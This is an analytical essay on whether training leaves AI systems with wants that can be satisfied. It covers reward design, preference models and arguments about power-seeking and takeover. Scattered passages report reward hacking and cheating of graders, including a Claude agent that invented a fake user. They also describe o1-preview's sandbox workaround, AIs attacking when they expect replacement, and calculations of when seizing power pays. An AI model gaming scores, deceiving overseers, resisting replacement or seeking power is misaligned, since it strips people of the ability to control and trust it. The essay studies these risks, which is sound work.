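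The size of the gap between the players hardly mattered in either setting, though it should matter a lot to a model with a strong positional want. This result seems to conflict with *neuralFOMO*, in which some models gave up points to reduce a peer's lead, but the instructions there may well have encouraged models to compete. Human writing is full of contests in which the characters try to win, and a prompt that sounds like a contest may be enough to make a model compete. If so, an AI might compete fiercely over data centers when someone publishes a ranking of them, and otherwise not compete over them at all.

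### Separating a want from a performance

None of these experiments had a model, acting as itself, choose between something practical and something merely impressive. Researchers could easily test this by giving a model a long computing job and 1,000 credits to spend on either more computing or a gold finish for its server. Other agents and potential clients would see the finish on a public page, but it would have no other effect. Researchers could then raise the price of the finish until the model stopped buying it, to measure how much computing the model would give up for it.

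A model that only wanted computing would never pay for the gold finish. If a model did pay, the researchers could have the clients announce that they would now choose contractors only by audited speed. The page would still be public, so a model that wanted to look better than its rivals would keep paying, while one that wanted the gold only to win contracts would stop. The researchers could then give every rival the same finish for free, to learn whether the model likes gold or wants to be ahead. The model should have no chance to buy anything after the last round, so that a patient model has no reason to save its credits.

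The researchers would also need to check whether the model was just playing a part. They could repeat the test with the model playing a tycoon, a monk and no character at all. If it bought gold only as the tycoon, it would be imitating one. If it bought gold with no character to play, under many different wordings, the behavior might still come from imitation, but this would matter less. A model that always acts like someone who loves gold will spend the budget on gold, so for practical purposes it wants gold.

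*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests another check for copying. Models read about two invented currencies of equal value, and one version added that people had preferred 28 units of the first to 26 units of the second. This is no evidence that people like the first currency better, because 28 units are worth more than 26. A model that favored the first currency afterwards would be copying the form of the statement without understanding it. In the data center test, researchers could similarly mention that other agents prefer two gold finishes to one silver one, and see whether the model starts to favor gold.

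Asking the model whether it wants the gold would also be useful. A model that says no but buys it may have learned to deny its wants, while one that says yes but won't spend any credits on it has probably learned to claim wants it doesn't have.

Even then, the test wouldn't show where the want came from. Trying it on a base model, which has had no post-training, wouldn't help much, because researchers would have to present the test as a story or a log of purchases, and the model would be playing a character again. Researchers could learn more by training two small models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text with as much status-seeking removed as possible, and then giving both the same post-training. If the second model bought just as much gold as the first, its preference for gold probably wouldn't have come from text about people trying to impress each other.

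## Which training objectives produce wants with no stopping point

An AI that learned to want gold, whether from novels or from its reviewers, would still have to learn how much is enough. Training can teach it this only by sometimes offering it more than enough.

Suppose an AI can never get more than 10 units of something during training. An AI that values every unit equally (*u* = *x*) and one that wants only 10 units (*u* = min(*x*, 10)) would both take all they can get, so they would earn identical scores. If someone offered them a thousand units after training, the first would make large sacrifices for the extra 990, while the second would make none.

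Offering an AI more than it needs teaches it to stop only if taking the surplus lowers its score. Otherwise, an AI that takes 15 units when it needs 10 scores as well as one that stops at 10. Say an AI has 15 credits, each of which buys either a chip or an hour of testing. It scores one point per chip, up to 10 chips, plus half a point per hour of testing. Buying 15 chips earns 10 points, while buying 10 chips and 5 hours of testing earns 12.5. Enough rounds of this would probably teach the AI to stop at 10 chips, at least in situations like the ones it trained on.

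### Goals that fit the same training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) formalizes this problem with a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every goal for which the agent's actions during training were the best available. For example, in the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set included both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

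Krakovna and Kramar then ask what an agent with a goal from this set would do in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Like Turner and colleagues, they take any goal in the set that favors shutting down and swap the value of being shut down with that of another new state, one that the agent can revisit repeatedly. The agent never visited either state in training, so the altered goal fits the training just as well. But it makes carrying on the better choice, because the agent can collect the high value many times, whereas it could shut down only once. If there are *n* such states, every goal that favors shutdown has *n* altered versions that don't, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% if there are nine such states.

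The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from the set. It also assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, no reward is negative, the agent cares a lot about the future, and nothing the agent can reach from the new situation appeared in training. The random pick seems the most doubtful assumption, since neural networks learn some patterns much more easily than others.

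The result is about shutdown, and it doesn't directly extend to wanting more and more. Suppose training covered holdings from 0 to 10 units, the AI could now have up to 1,000, and the value it placed on each amount was drawn at random. The AI's favorite amount would be above 10 about 99% of the time, because 990 of the 1,001 possible amounts are. But if its favorite were 613 units, the AI would not want a 614th. So if values are drawn at random, we should expect AIs that want more than they had in training, but not AIs that always want more.

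A better reason to expect *u* = *x* is that it's simple. If more was better in every case the AI encountered, "more is better" fits them all, while "more is better up to 10" adds a detail that no case required. The same could happen with resources in general. In the introduction to his dissertation, Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, imagines agents whose learned objectives give priority to staying alive and gaining resources, because doing so had improved their performance in training. (He says the scenario is implausibly specific and probably won't happen in detail.)

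Language models also get stopping points from their pretraining text. Few people in that text want forty umbrellas, so a model could learn when to stop buying them even if post-training never covered the subject. The text helps much less with money, because it is full of people who never stop wanting more.

### Points, profits and passes

Some reward functions have no maximum. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a game-playing agent that put collecting reward ahead of other measures of success. Suppose a boat race pays 100 points for finishing and 5 for each buoy hit, and the buoys keep reappearing. A boat that hits 21 buoys and never finishes gets 105 points, and the more time it has, the better this strategy becomes.

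Training runs end, so no agent collects points forever. But in the boat race, the agent stops because time runs out, and an agent that learned to want points would have no reason to stop if someone removed the clock. An AI that learned to want profit would have no stopping point either. Rewarding the logarithm of profit instead would make the AI want each additional dollar less than the last, but the reward would still have no upper limit.

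Discounting, or valuing later rewards less than earlier ones, caps the total reward an agent can get if the reward per step is capped. If each step's reward counts for 99% as much as the one before, then one point per step forever is worth 100 points in total. If the agent can keep raising its reward per step without limit, the total has no cap.

Many of the automatic checks used in training language models are pass/fail. A program that passes every test scores 1, however elegant it is. An AI that wanted only to pass the task it was given would therefore be satisfied once it passed. But a model usually gets one task at a time during training and can't ask for more, so "pass this task" and "pass as many tasks as possible" would produce the same behavior. An AI with the wider goal might later want chips to run more copies of itself so that it could pass more tasks.

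Even within one task, an AI could keep checking its work to make more certain of passing, as Bostrom's AI kept recounting its 32 paperclips. A small penalty for each check solves this. Suppose passing earns 1 point, the AI starts with a 10% chance of failing, and each check halves that chance but loses 0.01 points. The first three checks raise its expected score by 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125 before the penalty, so they are worth making. A fourth would add only 0.00625, so the AI submits its work. Developers who penalize slow or long answers create such stopping points, perhaps without thinking of them that way.

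### Scores learned from comparisons

The model that developers train to predict human ratings, called a preference model, often learns from raters' choices between two answers. It gives each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

*P* = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Only the difference between two scores matters. Raters should prefer A to B 73% of the time whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. So the scale has no natural zero, and no score on it means "good enough".

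The gap between A's score and B's score has no upper limit. A gap of 4.6 predicts that 99% of raters will prefer A, and a gap of 6.9 predicts 99.9%. If every rater prefers A, a bigger gap always fits the data better, although developers eventually stop training and may penalize very large scores.

Suppose reviewers compare data center designs containing between 0 and 5 kilograms of gold, and when two designs differ by one kilogram, they pick the one with more gold 73% of the time. The preference model learns that each kilogram adds 1 to the score. The comparisons don't determine what it will predict for 500 kilograms, but it might keep adding 1 per kilogram. An AI trained to get high scores from it could then learn to cover everything in gold, even if the reviewers would have hated the result. Turner mentions a real case with some of the same features, in which an agent exploited a learned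 reward predictor by hitting a Pong ball back and forth indefinitely.

The remedy is to show reviewers a few designs with far too much gold. If they prefer 5 kilograms to 10, the score has to fall somewhere between those amounts. A preference model can therefore learn how much is enough, but only from comparisons on both sides of that amount. Developers also commonly penalize a model for moving too far from its earlier behavior during this training. The penalty limits how much gold the model learns to propose, but that limit doesn't reflect how much gold the reviewers would like.

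A want for high ratings needn't be positional, since two models can both get excellent ratings. The same is true of a want for approval under Byrnes's Approval Reward.

### Grading against other attempts

A popular method for training models to reason is more like a contest. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score, then divides by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). Four attempts that score 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their adjusted scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The algorithm then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all four attempts score 1, every adjusted score is 0.

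This seems at first like the moving reference point that Rayo and Becker gave their forager, because success no longer counts once it's normal. You might therefore expect a model trained this way to become competitive or never satisfied.

But the attempts all come from the same model, and normally none of them can see or affect the others. Say one way of solving a problem works 80% of the time and another works 50% of the time. The 80% method has the better expected score whatever the other attempts do, and subtracting an average doesn't change that. The subtraction mainly makes learning steadier, by helping to distinguish a good attempt from an easy problem. If all four attempts score zero after the subtraction, the algorithm leaves the weights unchanged because the group contains nothing to learn from. The model doesn't have to find a new way to excel to get its reward back.

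This would change if the attempts shared a workspace and one of the two successful attempts could delete the other's answer. The scores would become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the remaining successful attempt would get an adjusted score of +1.73 instead of +1. Training with the same formula would then reward sabotage. That reward depends on one attempt being able to interfere with another, so developers have a good reason to prevent interference.

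In a tournament, the goal is to beat others. For example, two AIs might submit data center designs that a judge marks out of 100. One AI's design is worth 70 marks and its rival's is worth 75. The first AI can use its remaining time either to improve its own design to 74, which would still lose, or to interfere with the rival's design and lower it to 69, which would win.

| What the AI does | Its own mark | Rival's mark | Reward if marks count | Reward if only winning counts |
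|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves its own design | 74 | 75 | 74 | 0 |
| Damages the rival's design | 70 | 69 | 70 | 1 |

An AI rewarded for its marks does better by improving its own work, while one rewarded for winning can also gain by damaging its rival's. If the judges like gold and each AI can see how much the other is using, each must always use a bit more than its rival to win. Rewarding an AI for winning would therefore be the most direct way to make it want the grandest data center.

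In self-play, an AI practices against copies of itself, so again no level of skill guarantees a reward. The AI wins about half its games however skilled it is, because its opponent improves at the same rate. The reward for each game is still limited, though, since winning by a huge margin usually earns the same reward as winning narrowly. An AI could easily learn to want to win its current game without wanting to outdo anyone after it ends.

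### Agents that are never satisfied

Developers might also give an AI rising standards on purpose, because they can help it learn. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested this with simulated agents looking for food on a grid. Finding food paid 1, stepping on poison cost 1, and nearly all other squares paid nothing. The agents learned by trial and error, but instead of learning directly from what the task paid, they learned from

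*f* = *w*₁*r* + *w*₂(*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃(*r* − *ρ*).

Here *r* is the reward from the task, *Q* is the value the agent had learned to expect from that move, and *ρ* is an aspiration level. The weights *w* set how much each part counts. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of weights along with many aspiration levels, and picked the agents that collected the most *r*, however low their *f* was.

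| Setting (7 × 7 grid) | Task reward only | Expectations only | Aspiration only | Expectations and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands somewhere random after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The aspiration level mattered a lot because it made the agents explore. With an aspiration of 0.95, an empty square gives a reward of 0 − 0.95 = −0.95. The agent quickly learns negative values for squares it has already tried, while unvisited squares still have a value of zero, so it keeps moving to new ones. The food gives a reward of only 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which is just enough to keep the agent there.

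A low estimate of the food's value is useful if the food later moves. In a smaller version of the task, the estimated value of the food square approached 100 for the ordinary agent and 5 for an agent with an aspiration. When the food disappeared, the ordinary agent stayed on the empty square for a long time, but the agent with the aspiration soon searched elsewhere.

Setting the aspiration too high did harm on a larger grid where every meal sent the agents somewhere else. Some agents with a fixed aspiration developed an aversion to food because eating sent them back to squares they had learned to dislike, so they took needlessly long routes to their next meal. By contrast, an agent with an aspiration below zero gets a positive reward for standing on an empty square and will most likely never find any food.

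Dubey and colleagues also had agents choose repeatedly between ten options, like slot machines, whose average payouts drifted over time. The best strategy they found was to start with an aspiration of 1.5 and raise it by 0.005 at every step, reaching 6.5 after a thousand steps. An agent using this strategy earned 34,609, compared with 32,220 for the agent that learned only from the payouts. But its own reward *f*, which the researchers use as a simple stand-in for happiness, kept falling because its aspirations rose faster than its earnings.

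This may give developers a reason to build in something like human restlessness, even for an AI without the limited feelings of Rayo and Becker's forager. I don't expect many developers to need it.

When payouts stayed constant, a standard method that favors options the agent knows little about earned 4,876, while the best agent with aspirations earned 4,796. An AI can therefore explore without being dissatisfied. The agents with aspirations did better when payouts changed abruptly, which the standard method wasn't designed for. When the ten options were nearly equal, aspirations didn't improve the agents' choices and only lowered *f*.

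The simulations also don't show agents acquiring a positional want, because the researchers set the aspiration levels themselves and no agent compared itself with another. In a task that never ends, subtracting a fixed aspiration from every reward doesn't change which behavior is best, only how quickly the agent finds it. An AI trained this way could therefore end up wanting only its food.

### Rewards for getting back to normal

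A reward function can also have a stopping point built in. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes that animals get a reward for moving closer to a set point, such as a normal body temperature. The distance from the set point is the "drive", and the reward is how much the drive falls.

Suppose an AI has a set point of 100 chips and owns 90. Buying 6 more reduces its distance from the set point from 10 to 4, for a reward of 6. Buying another 6 would take it to 102, for a reward of only 2, and a third purchase of 6 would take it to 108, for a reward of −6.

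The AI also has to discount later rewards. Without discounting, it could go from 90 chips to 150 and then back to 100 for a total reward of −40 + 50 = 10, the same as going straight to 100. If the second step counts for only 90% as much as the first, the detour is worth −40 + 45 = 5, so the direct route is better because it is still worth 10. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, maximizing reward is the same as minimizing deviations from the set point.

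An agent with a set point can still act in advance to protect it. In one experiment, animals received alcohol injections that lowered their body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days, they learned to counteract the drop when they noticed the signal. When the signal came without an injection, their temperature rose above normal. An AI that wanted exactly 100 chips might similarly prepare for losses by building up spare parts, guards or savings, and these preparations could keep growing even after it had all 100.

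*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) expresses this kind of goal as a formal objective. Such an objective can also penalize deviations in only one direction, which would give an AI that minds having too few chips but not too many.

### Whether language models keep to a target

A language model given a target may not keep to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on simple numerical tasks that lasted 100 steps. After each step, the model saw its rewards and penalties and chose how much to consume next. Each model attempted each task ten times.

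Both models mostly did well with a single target, keeping the level close to it and waiting when random changes had pushed the level too high. With two independent targets, both models sometimes drove one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for 41 steps, then kept adding to one level until it was more than 200 above its target of 100. In another run, one level finished 10,978 above its target. Near the end, the model was adding 320 units at a time, which earned it 320 points for consumption but incurred a penalty of more than 100,000 for the excess.

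A related task had no upper limits but offered diminishing returns, so the best plan was to divide effort between two goals. Both models tended to put everything into one of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku finished one run with 1,076 units of one good and 154 of the other. Telling the models to balance the two goals helped but didn't eliminate the problem.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble runaway maximization, and they suggest several possible causes. Models may default to maximizing when they are unsure, training may have taught them to add rewards together in a way that favors extremes, or they may just be copying their own recent answers. The last explanation seems the most likely for the most extreme run. An AI that was greedy for reward would have noticed the penalties, but the model's additions went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and so on, as you'd expect from a system continuing a number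 sequence.

Both models were also small, and much more capable ones have replaced them. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated a test in which agents share a fishery. GPT-4o mini overfished until the stock collapsed, while the larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept it going for the full 12 months. So BioBlue is fair evidence that a model can understand a target and still drift from it over a long task, but weak evidence that current models have insatiable wants.

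### Wanting a high score

An AI might also learn to want the score itself. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as calling it "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. Part of the worry, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), is that training rewards AIs for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano also said that AIs already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

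One of his examples was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge during a safety evaluation. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a second user to argue that its request was reasonable. The agent may have wanted only to complete that one challenge. A satiable want can still lead to extreme behavior before it is satisfied, as with the diver who is running out of air.

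*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an August 2026 finding by the evaluator METR that agents worked to understand how a test scored them so that the scorer would accept their cheats.

Whether anything could satisfy such an AI depends on what it has learned to count as a high score.

| What the AI wants | What would satisfy it |
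|---|---|
| To pass the task in front of it | A pass it can be nearly sure of |
| The largest possible number | Nothing, unless the scale has a maximum |
| As many passes as possible | Nothing, because there could always be more tasks |
| A higher score than other AIs | A lead that no rival can close |

The difference would matter most if the AI had a chance to seize power. Suppose an AI wants only to pass its current task and is already 99.9% sure of passing. Seizing power could improve its chances by at most 0.1 percentage points, so it would refuse if the attempt had even a 1% chance of making it fail. Now suppose the AI wants as many passes as possible and expects to get a million. If seizing power would let it get a billion, it would try even with a 99% chance of ending up with none, because 1% of a billion is 10 million.

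Pass/fail training on separate tasks is consistent with both an AI that wants full marks on its current task and one that wants to keep passing more tasks. The narrower want may be easier to learn, since what a model does in one task doesn't normally affect its score in another, and developers might be able to reward an AI that has it with high scores. Researchers could test for the wider want by confirming to a model, early in a long session, that it has already received full marks. If the model then used its remaining time to find more tasks to pass, it would want more than full marks on one task.

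## Whether one insatiable want makes the whole agent insatiable

Training would probably leave a capable AI with many wants, some that can be fully satisfied and some that can't. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one want of the second kind is enough to make the whole AI impossible to satisfy. They are right that such an AI would always prefer to have more, but how much it would risk to get more depends on how the extra compares with what it already has.

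### Adding up the wants

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a person who wants enough oxygen and also wants to make the world better. The want for oxygen can be satisfied, but the person can always find something else to improve, so they are never fully satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could likewise get enough energy for nearly everything it wanted from one nuclear power plant and still use the rest of the universe for whatever else it wanted.

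Suppose an AI has 99 wants. Satisfying each one takes one unit of resources and is worth 1 to the AI. It also has a slight taste for gold plating, and each unit it spends on gold is worth 0.001 to it, however much it has already spent.

| Resources | Spent on the 99 wants | Spent on gold | Gold's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 99 | 101 | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 901 | 90.1% |
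| 1,000,000 | 99 | 999,901 | 99.99% |

The AI cares a thousand times less about a unit of gold than about any of its other wants, and researchers who studied it while it had 99 units would never see it buy gold. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) makes a similar point about people who seem to have no large ambitions. Nobody has offered them the universe, so we can't conclude they would turn it down.

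He also argues that if training gives an AI a hundred different wants, at least one of them will probably benefit from a little more energy however much the AI has. If each want had a 5% chance of being like this, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 99.4%. With a 0.1% chance each, it would be only about 10%. But wants that come from the same training are unlikely to be independent, so a long list of them is weaker evidence that one is insatiable than this calculation suggests. Nearly all of them might have stopping points if training often penalized waste, and hardly any might if it never did.

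The sum can also work in people's favor. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave us that light with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. Some commenters replied that Arnault does give money to charity, and that a superintelligence might care about people a little. If it did, a very small want could be enough, because it would give up so little by leaving Earth alone. Others pointed out that an AI might care about some distorted version of us, or care too little to provide what we need to survive.

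### Whether an easygoing AI would stay easygoing

Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason not to expect AIs that are content with a few gigawatts. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another one.

He also thinks that training AIs on hard problems makes them tenacious. His example is a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to retrieve hidden text from a program that had failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed, and started a new copy of the program with a command that displayed the text. This is good evidence that a model will work around obstacles, but not that it has an insatiable want, because retrieving the text may have been all it wanted.

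*Can we just make it lazy?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI might be dangerous even if developers made it lazy, because it could build a harder-working AI to do everything for it. Say a lazy AI accepts any plan that has at least a 99% chance of getting a data center built on time. Ordering parts from a supplier would qualify, but so might building a second AI that takes over the supplier. The lazy AI has no objection to the takeover, which may be less work for it.

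But the lazy AI would have the same problem as human developers, because it would have to make sure its servant wanted the right things. If there were a 5% chance that the servant would do something else entirely, the plan wouldn't meet the 99% standard. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that is already very good at building other AIs.

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the sum of satiable and insatiable wants a simplification of a deeper claim. They think that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than pushing it only a little, not too hard, and without building anything that pushes harder. Developers could penalize an AI for excessive effort on practice problems, but Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would be a superficial fix that fails by the time the AI can cure cancer.

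The arithmetic of the sum is hard to dispute, so the disagreement is about what training tends to produce. A want with no stopping point may be simpler, but language models can learn from human writing when to stop. Nobody has yet pushed an easygoing AI to the level Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

### Checking and guarding

Even an AI with one modest goal might never finish with it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that only wants a particular car to be red. After painting it, the AI could use more energy to make extra sure the car was red, then build defenses so that nobody could ever paint it blue. Bostrom calls this problem "infrastructure profusion", according to *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Turner has a similar worry about a superintelligent theorem prover that turns the planet into computers to maximize its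 chance of proving a conjecture.

Checking gives an AI much less reason for drastic action than guarding does. Suppose an AI values having a red car at 1 and thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that its car isn't red. Removing that doubt would be worth only a billionth. The AI might use spare energy for another check, but it wouldn't start a war to get more energy, because a war could easily wreck the car.

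Checking is also useful only if the AI can act on what it finds. If it wanted the car to be red at noon yesterday, it can't change what color the car was then, so it has no reason to check again unless it also wants to know. An AI that wants to paint the car as soon as possible does have a reason to check, because it can try again if it failed.

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* adds that working out the best plan uses resources too. An AI that wants to complete a task without using much computing power has to count the power it uses to choose a plan, so it may settle for a decent plan even while maximizing its utility. This helps only while the AI has some reason to save computing power.

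Guarding the car can be worth far more. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone repaints or destroys it. The chance that it stays red for 10,000 years is then about 0.005%. If the AI could cut the yearly risk to 0.001%, that chance would rise to about 90%. For an AI that wants the car to be red throughout those 10,000 years, the defenses are worth about 90% of the value of achieving its whole goal, while for an AI that cares only about the coming year, they are worth less than 0.1%.

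The length of time an AI cares about may therefore matter more than how many red cars it wants. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* accepts that maximizing utility often leads an agent to want control of everything, but makes exceptions for agents that are easy to satiate and for those that care only about the near future.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI with only satiable wants would probably be bad for people. It might need a whole solar system to be satisfied, and it would start with the materials on Earth because they are closest. Even if it wanted nothing more than it already had, it might see people as a threat because they could build a rival superintelligence.

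### How much an AI would risk for more

Suppose an AI has everything it needs, which is worth 1 to it, and could try to seize another million units. If it fails, it loses everything. If success would add *G* to the value of what it has, and the chance of failure is *q*, then trying is worth (1 − *q*)(1 + *G*) on average. That is better than a certain 1 if

*q* < *G*/(1 + *G*).

If an AI values each unit of gold at 0.001, *G* is 1,000, and the AI tries unless failure is at least about 99.9% likely. A second AI, which values any amount of gold at no more than 0.001, tries only if failure is less than about 0.1% likely. Both AIs prefer more gold to less, but only the first would take a large risk to get it.

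The difference disappears if success is nearly certain. With a one-in-a-million chance of failure, both AIs would try. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with superintelligences that people couldn't stop, so a small, bounded taste for gold may be little comfort in that case.

It matters more for AIs that might win a conflict with humanity but couldn't be confident of it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that these AIs are less likely to succeed and also have less reason to try. In Shulman's account, the important comparison is between how well the AI expects to do by cooperating, by winning and by losing. If these are worth *C*, *S* and *F*, the AI attacks when

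*q* < (*S* − *C*)/(*S* − *F*).

For the AI with the tiny taste for gold, *S* is 1.001, *C* is 1 and *F* is 0, which gives the same 0.1%. If it expects a 50% chance that its developers will replace it and it will lose everything even if it cooperates, *C* falls to 0.5, and the AI attacks unless failure is more than about 50% likely. Its taste for gold barely affects this decision. An AI can take large risks because it expects to lose what it has, even if all its wants are satiable.

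### Staking the world on a coin flip

In 2025, Bostrom distinguished satiable from insatiable values with the example of risking the world for a 50% chance of doubling it. If an agent's utility from *x* worlds is *u* = *x*, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as keeping its one world, so the agent is indifferent. If *u* = √*x*, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.71, so the agent refuses.

Refusing this gamble doesn't show that an agent is cautious in general, because the prize is only twice the stake. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that our civilization could ever affect about 10²² stars. The table shows how likely success would have to be before an agent would risk its one world for a chance at two, or at one for each of those stars.

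| Value of *x* worlds | Chance needed for 2 worlds | Chance needed for 10²² worlds |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 50% | 1 in 10²² |
| √*x* | 71% | 1 in 100 billion |
| ln(1 + *x*) | 63% | 1.4% |
| 1 − e^(−*x*) | 73% | 63% |
| min(*x*, 1) | Never worth it | Never worth it |

The agent with *u* = √*x* turns down Bostrom's gamble but would give up its world for a slightly better than one-in-100-billion chance of getting all the others. The agent with logarithmic utility is much more careful, but would still accept a 98% chance of losing everything. Only the agents whose utility has a ceiling still require good odds when the prize is this big.

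Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory reckless if a tiny chance of a large enough prize is always better than a sure thing. Under a reckless theory, it could be better to give up a guaranteed 100 more years of life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vastly longer life, even though you would almost certainly die right away.

Recklessness is surprisingly hard to avoid. Suppose someone repeatedly offers an agent a much larger prize in return for a 1% cut in its chance of winning, from 100% to 99%, then to 98.01%, and so on. Each offer looks attractive, but after accepting 459 of them the agent has less than a 1% chance of getting anything. To avoid this, it must at some point refuse to give up a sliver of probability for any prize, however enormous, or else rank the gambles inconsistently. Beckstead and Thomas call the refusal timidity.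 It may be a strange way to value human lives, but in an AI that likes gold it would be a very welcome trait. (Developers might also try to train an AI to dislike risk directly.)

A ceiling makes an agent cautious only if the agent is reasonably close to it. An agent that values *x* worlds at 1 − e^(−*x*/1,000,000,000) and has one world would stake it on two if the chance of success were just 50.00000003%. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about moral views that put a ceiling on the value of the whole universe. Our civilization can probably change that value only slightly, and a curve that is leveling off is almost straight over a small enough stretch. So an AI that cares about all the gold in the universe might gamble its own gold much more readily than an AI that cares only about what it owns.

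### Wants about how to act

An AI could also have wants about its own conduct. It might want the million units but be unwilling to steal them, just as Thorstad would like more money but wouldn't rob a bank. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that someone who values resources without limit can still accept a rule against gambling everything on a tiny chance. Similarly, an AI could think a world with more gold would be better and still refuse to do what it would take to bring it about.

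How well this works depends on the form the refusal takes. Suppose again that each unit of gold is worth 0.001 to the AI:

- If stealing bothers it by a fixed 10, it won't steal 5,000 units, but it will steal 20,000.
- If stealing bothers it by 0.002 for every unit it takes, theft never pays, whatever the amount.
- If it has an absolute rule against theft, the amount doesn't matter at all.

An insatiable want eventually outweighs a fixed dislike of stealing, but a dislike that grows with the size of the theft can always outweigh the want. So an AI's one insatiable want could be to avoid doing harm. Such an AI would never be satisfied, but it wouldn't threaten its neighbors' property, though it could still dig up gold that belongs to nobody.

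The sum argument also assumes that the values of different wants add up, but they might multiply instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a similar model for the value of the future, in which one serious flaw can ruin everything else. In their example, six factors average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02 because one of them is 0.03. An AI might similarly multiply the value of its possessions by how honest it has been, on a scale from 0 to 1. If fraud reduced its honesty to 0, a million stolen units would be worth nothing to it. But if its honesty fell only to 0.01, possessions worth 1,001 would still count for about 10, more than the 1 it started with.

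Weak scruples would therefore probably not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people care about chimpanzees and try to protect them, yet chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood. Hardly anyone wants to harm chimpanzees, but too few people care enough about them to give up the land.

A rule that covers only what an AI does itself would also let it build another AI to steal for it, much as the lazy AI built a servant to do its work. The rule would have to cover what the AI knowingly causes too. But an AI that affects the whole economy knowingly causes a great deal, and forbidding all of it would leave the AI unable to act, so someone would have to decide which effects count.

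### Staying ahead of a rival

Positional wants can use up enormous resources even if the prize never gets any bigger. Suppose two AIs compete for admiration worth 100 units in total, and each gets a share in proportion to what it spends on gold. If one spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the AI that spends *x* ends up with

100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

If its rival spends 1 on gold, an AI does best by spending 9. The rival's best reply is then 21, the best reply to that is about 24.8, and both soon settle at 25. Each gets half the admiration, worth 50, and has 25 left after spending. If both had stopped at 1, they would have had the same admiration and 49 left. With ten AIs, each gets admiration worth 10 and spends 9, so together they waste 90% of what the admiration is worth.

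The AIs stop spending at 25 each because they have other uses for their resources. If they have satisfied most of their other wants, and an extra unit is worth only 0.01 elsewhere, they spend 2,500 each. If extra units are worth nothing elsewhere, they spend everything they have and are still equal. So a want for a limited prize can use up all the resources left over from other wants, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect an insatiable want to do.

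Wanting to be first has a different effect on how much risk an AI will take. Suppose first place is worth 1, any other place is worth 0, and the AI wants nothing else. If it is safely in first place, it has no reason to gamble for more gold, but if it is in second place, it has nothing to lose and would take any gamble that might put it ahead. If it had one world and its rival had one and a half, it would stake its world on getting two even with a one-in-a-million chance of success. An AI with other wants would be more careful. If it would lose other things worth 1 by failing, and first place would add 0.2, it would gamble only if the chance of failure were below about 17%.

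An AI that wants first place may also have to defend it for as long as rivals can build. Staying ahead might use 10 units of resources a year, while permanently stopping the only rival from building might use 200 units once. After 20 years, staying ahead would have used more than stopping the rival. An AI that wanted to keep first place for centuries would therefore have a reason to attack, even though a larger lead is worth nothing to it.

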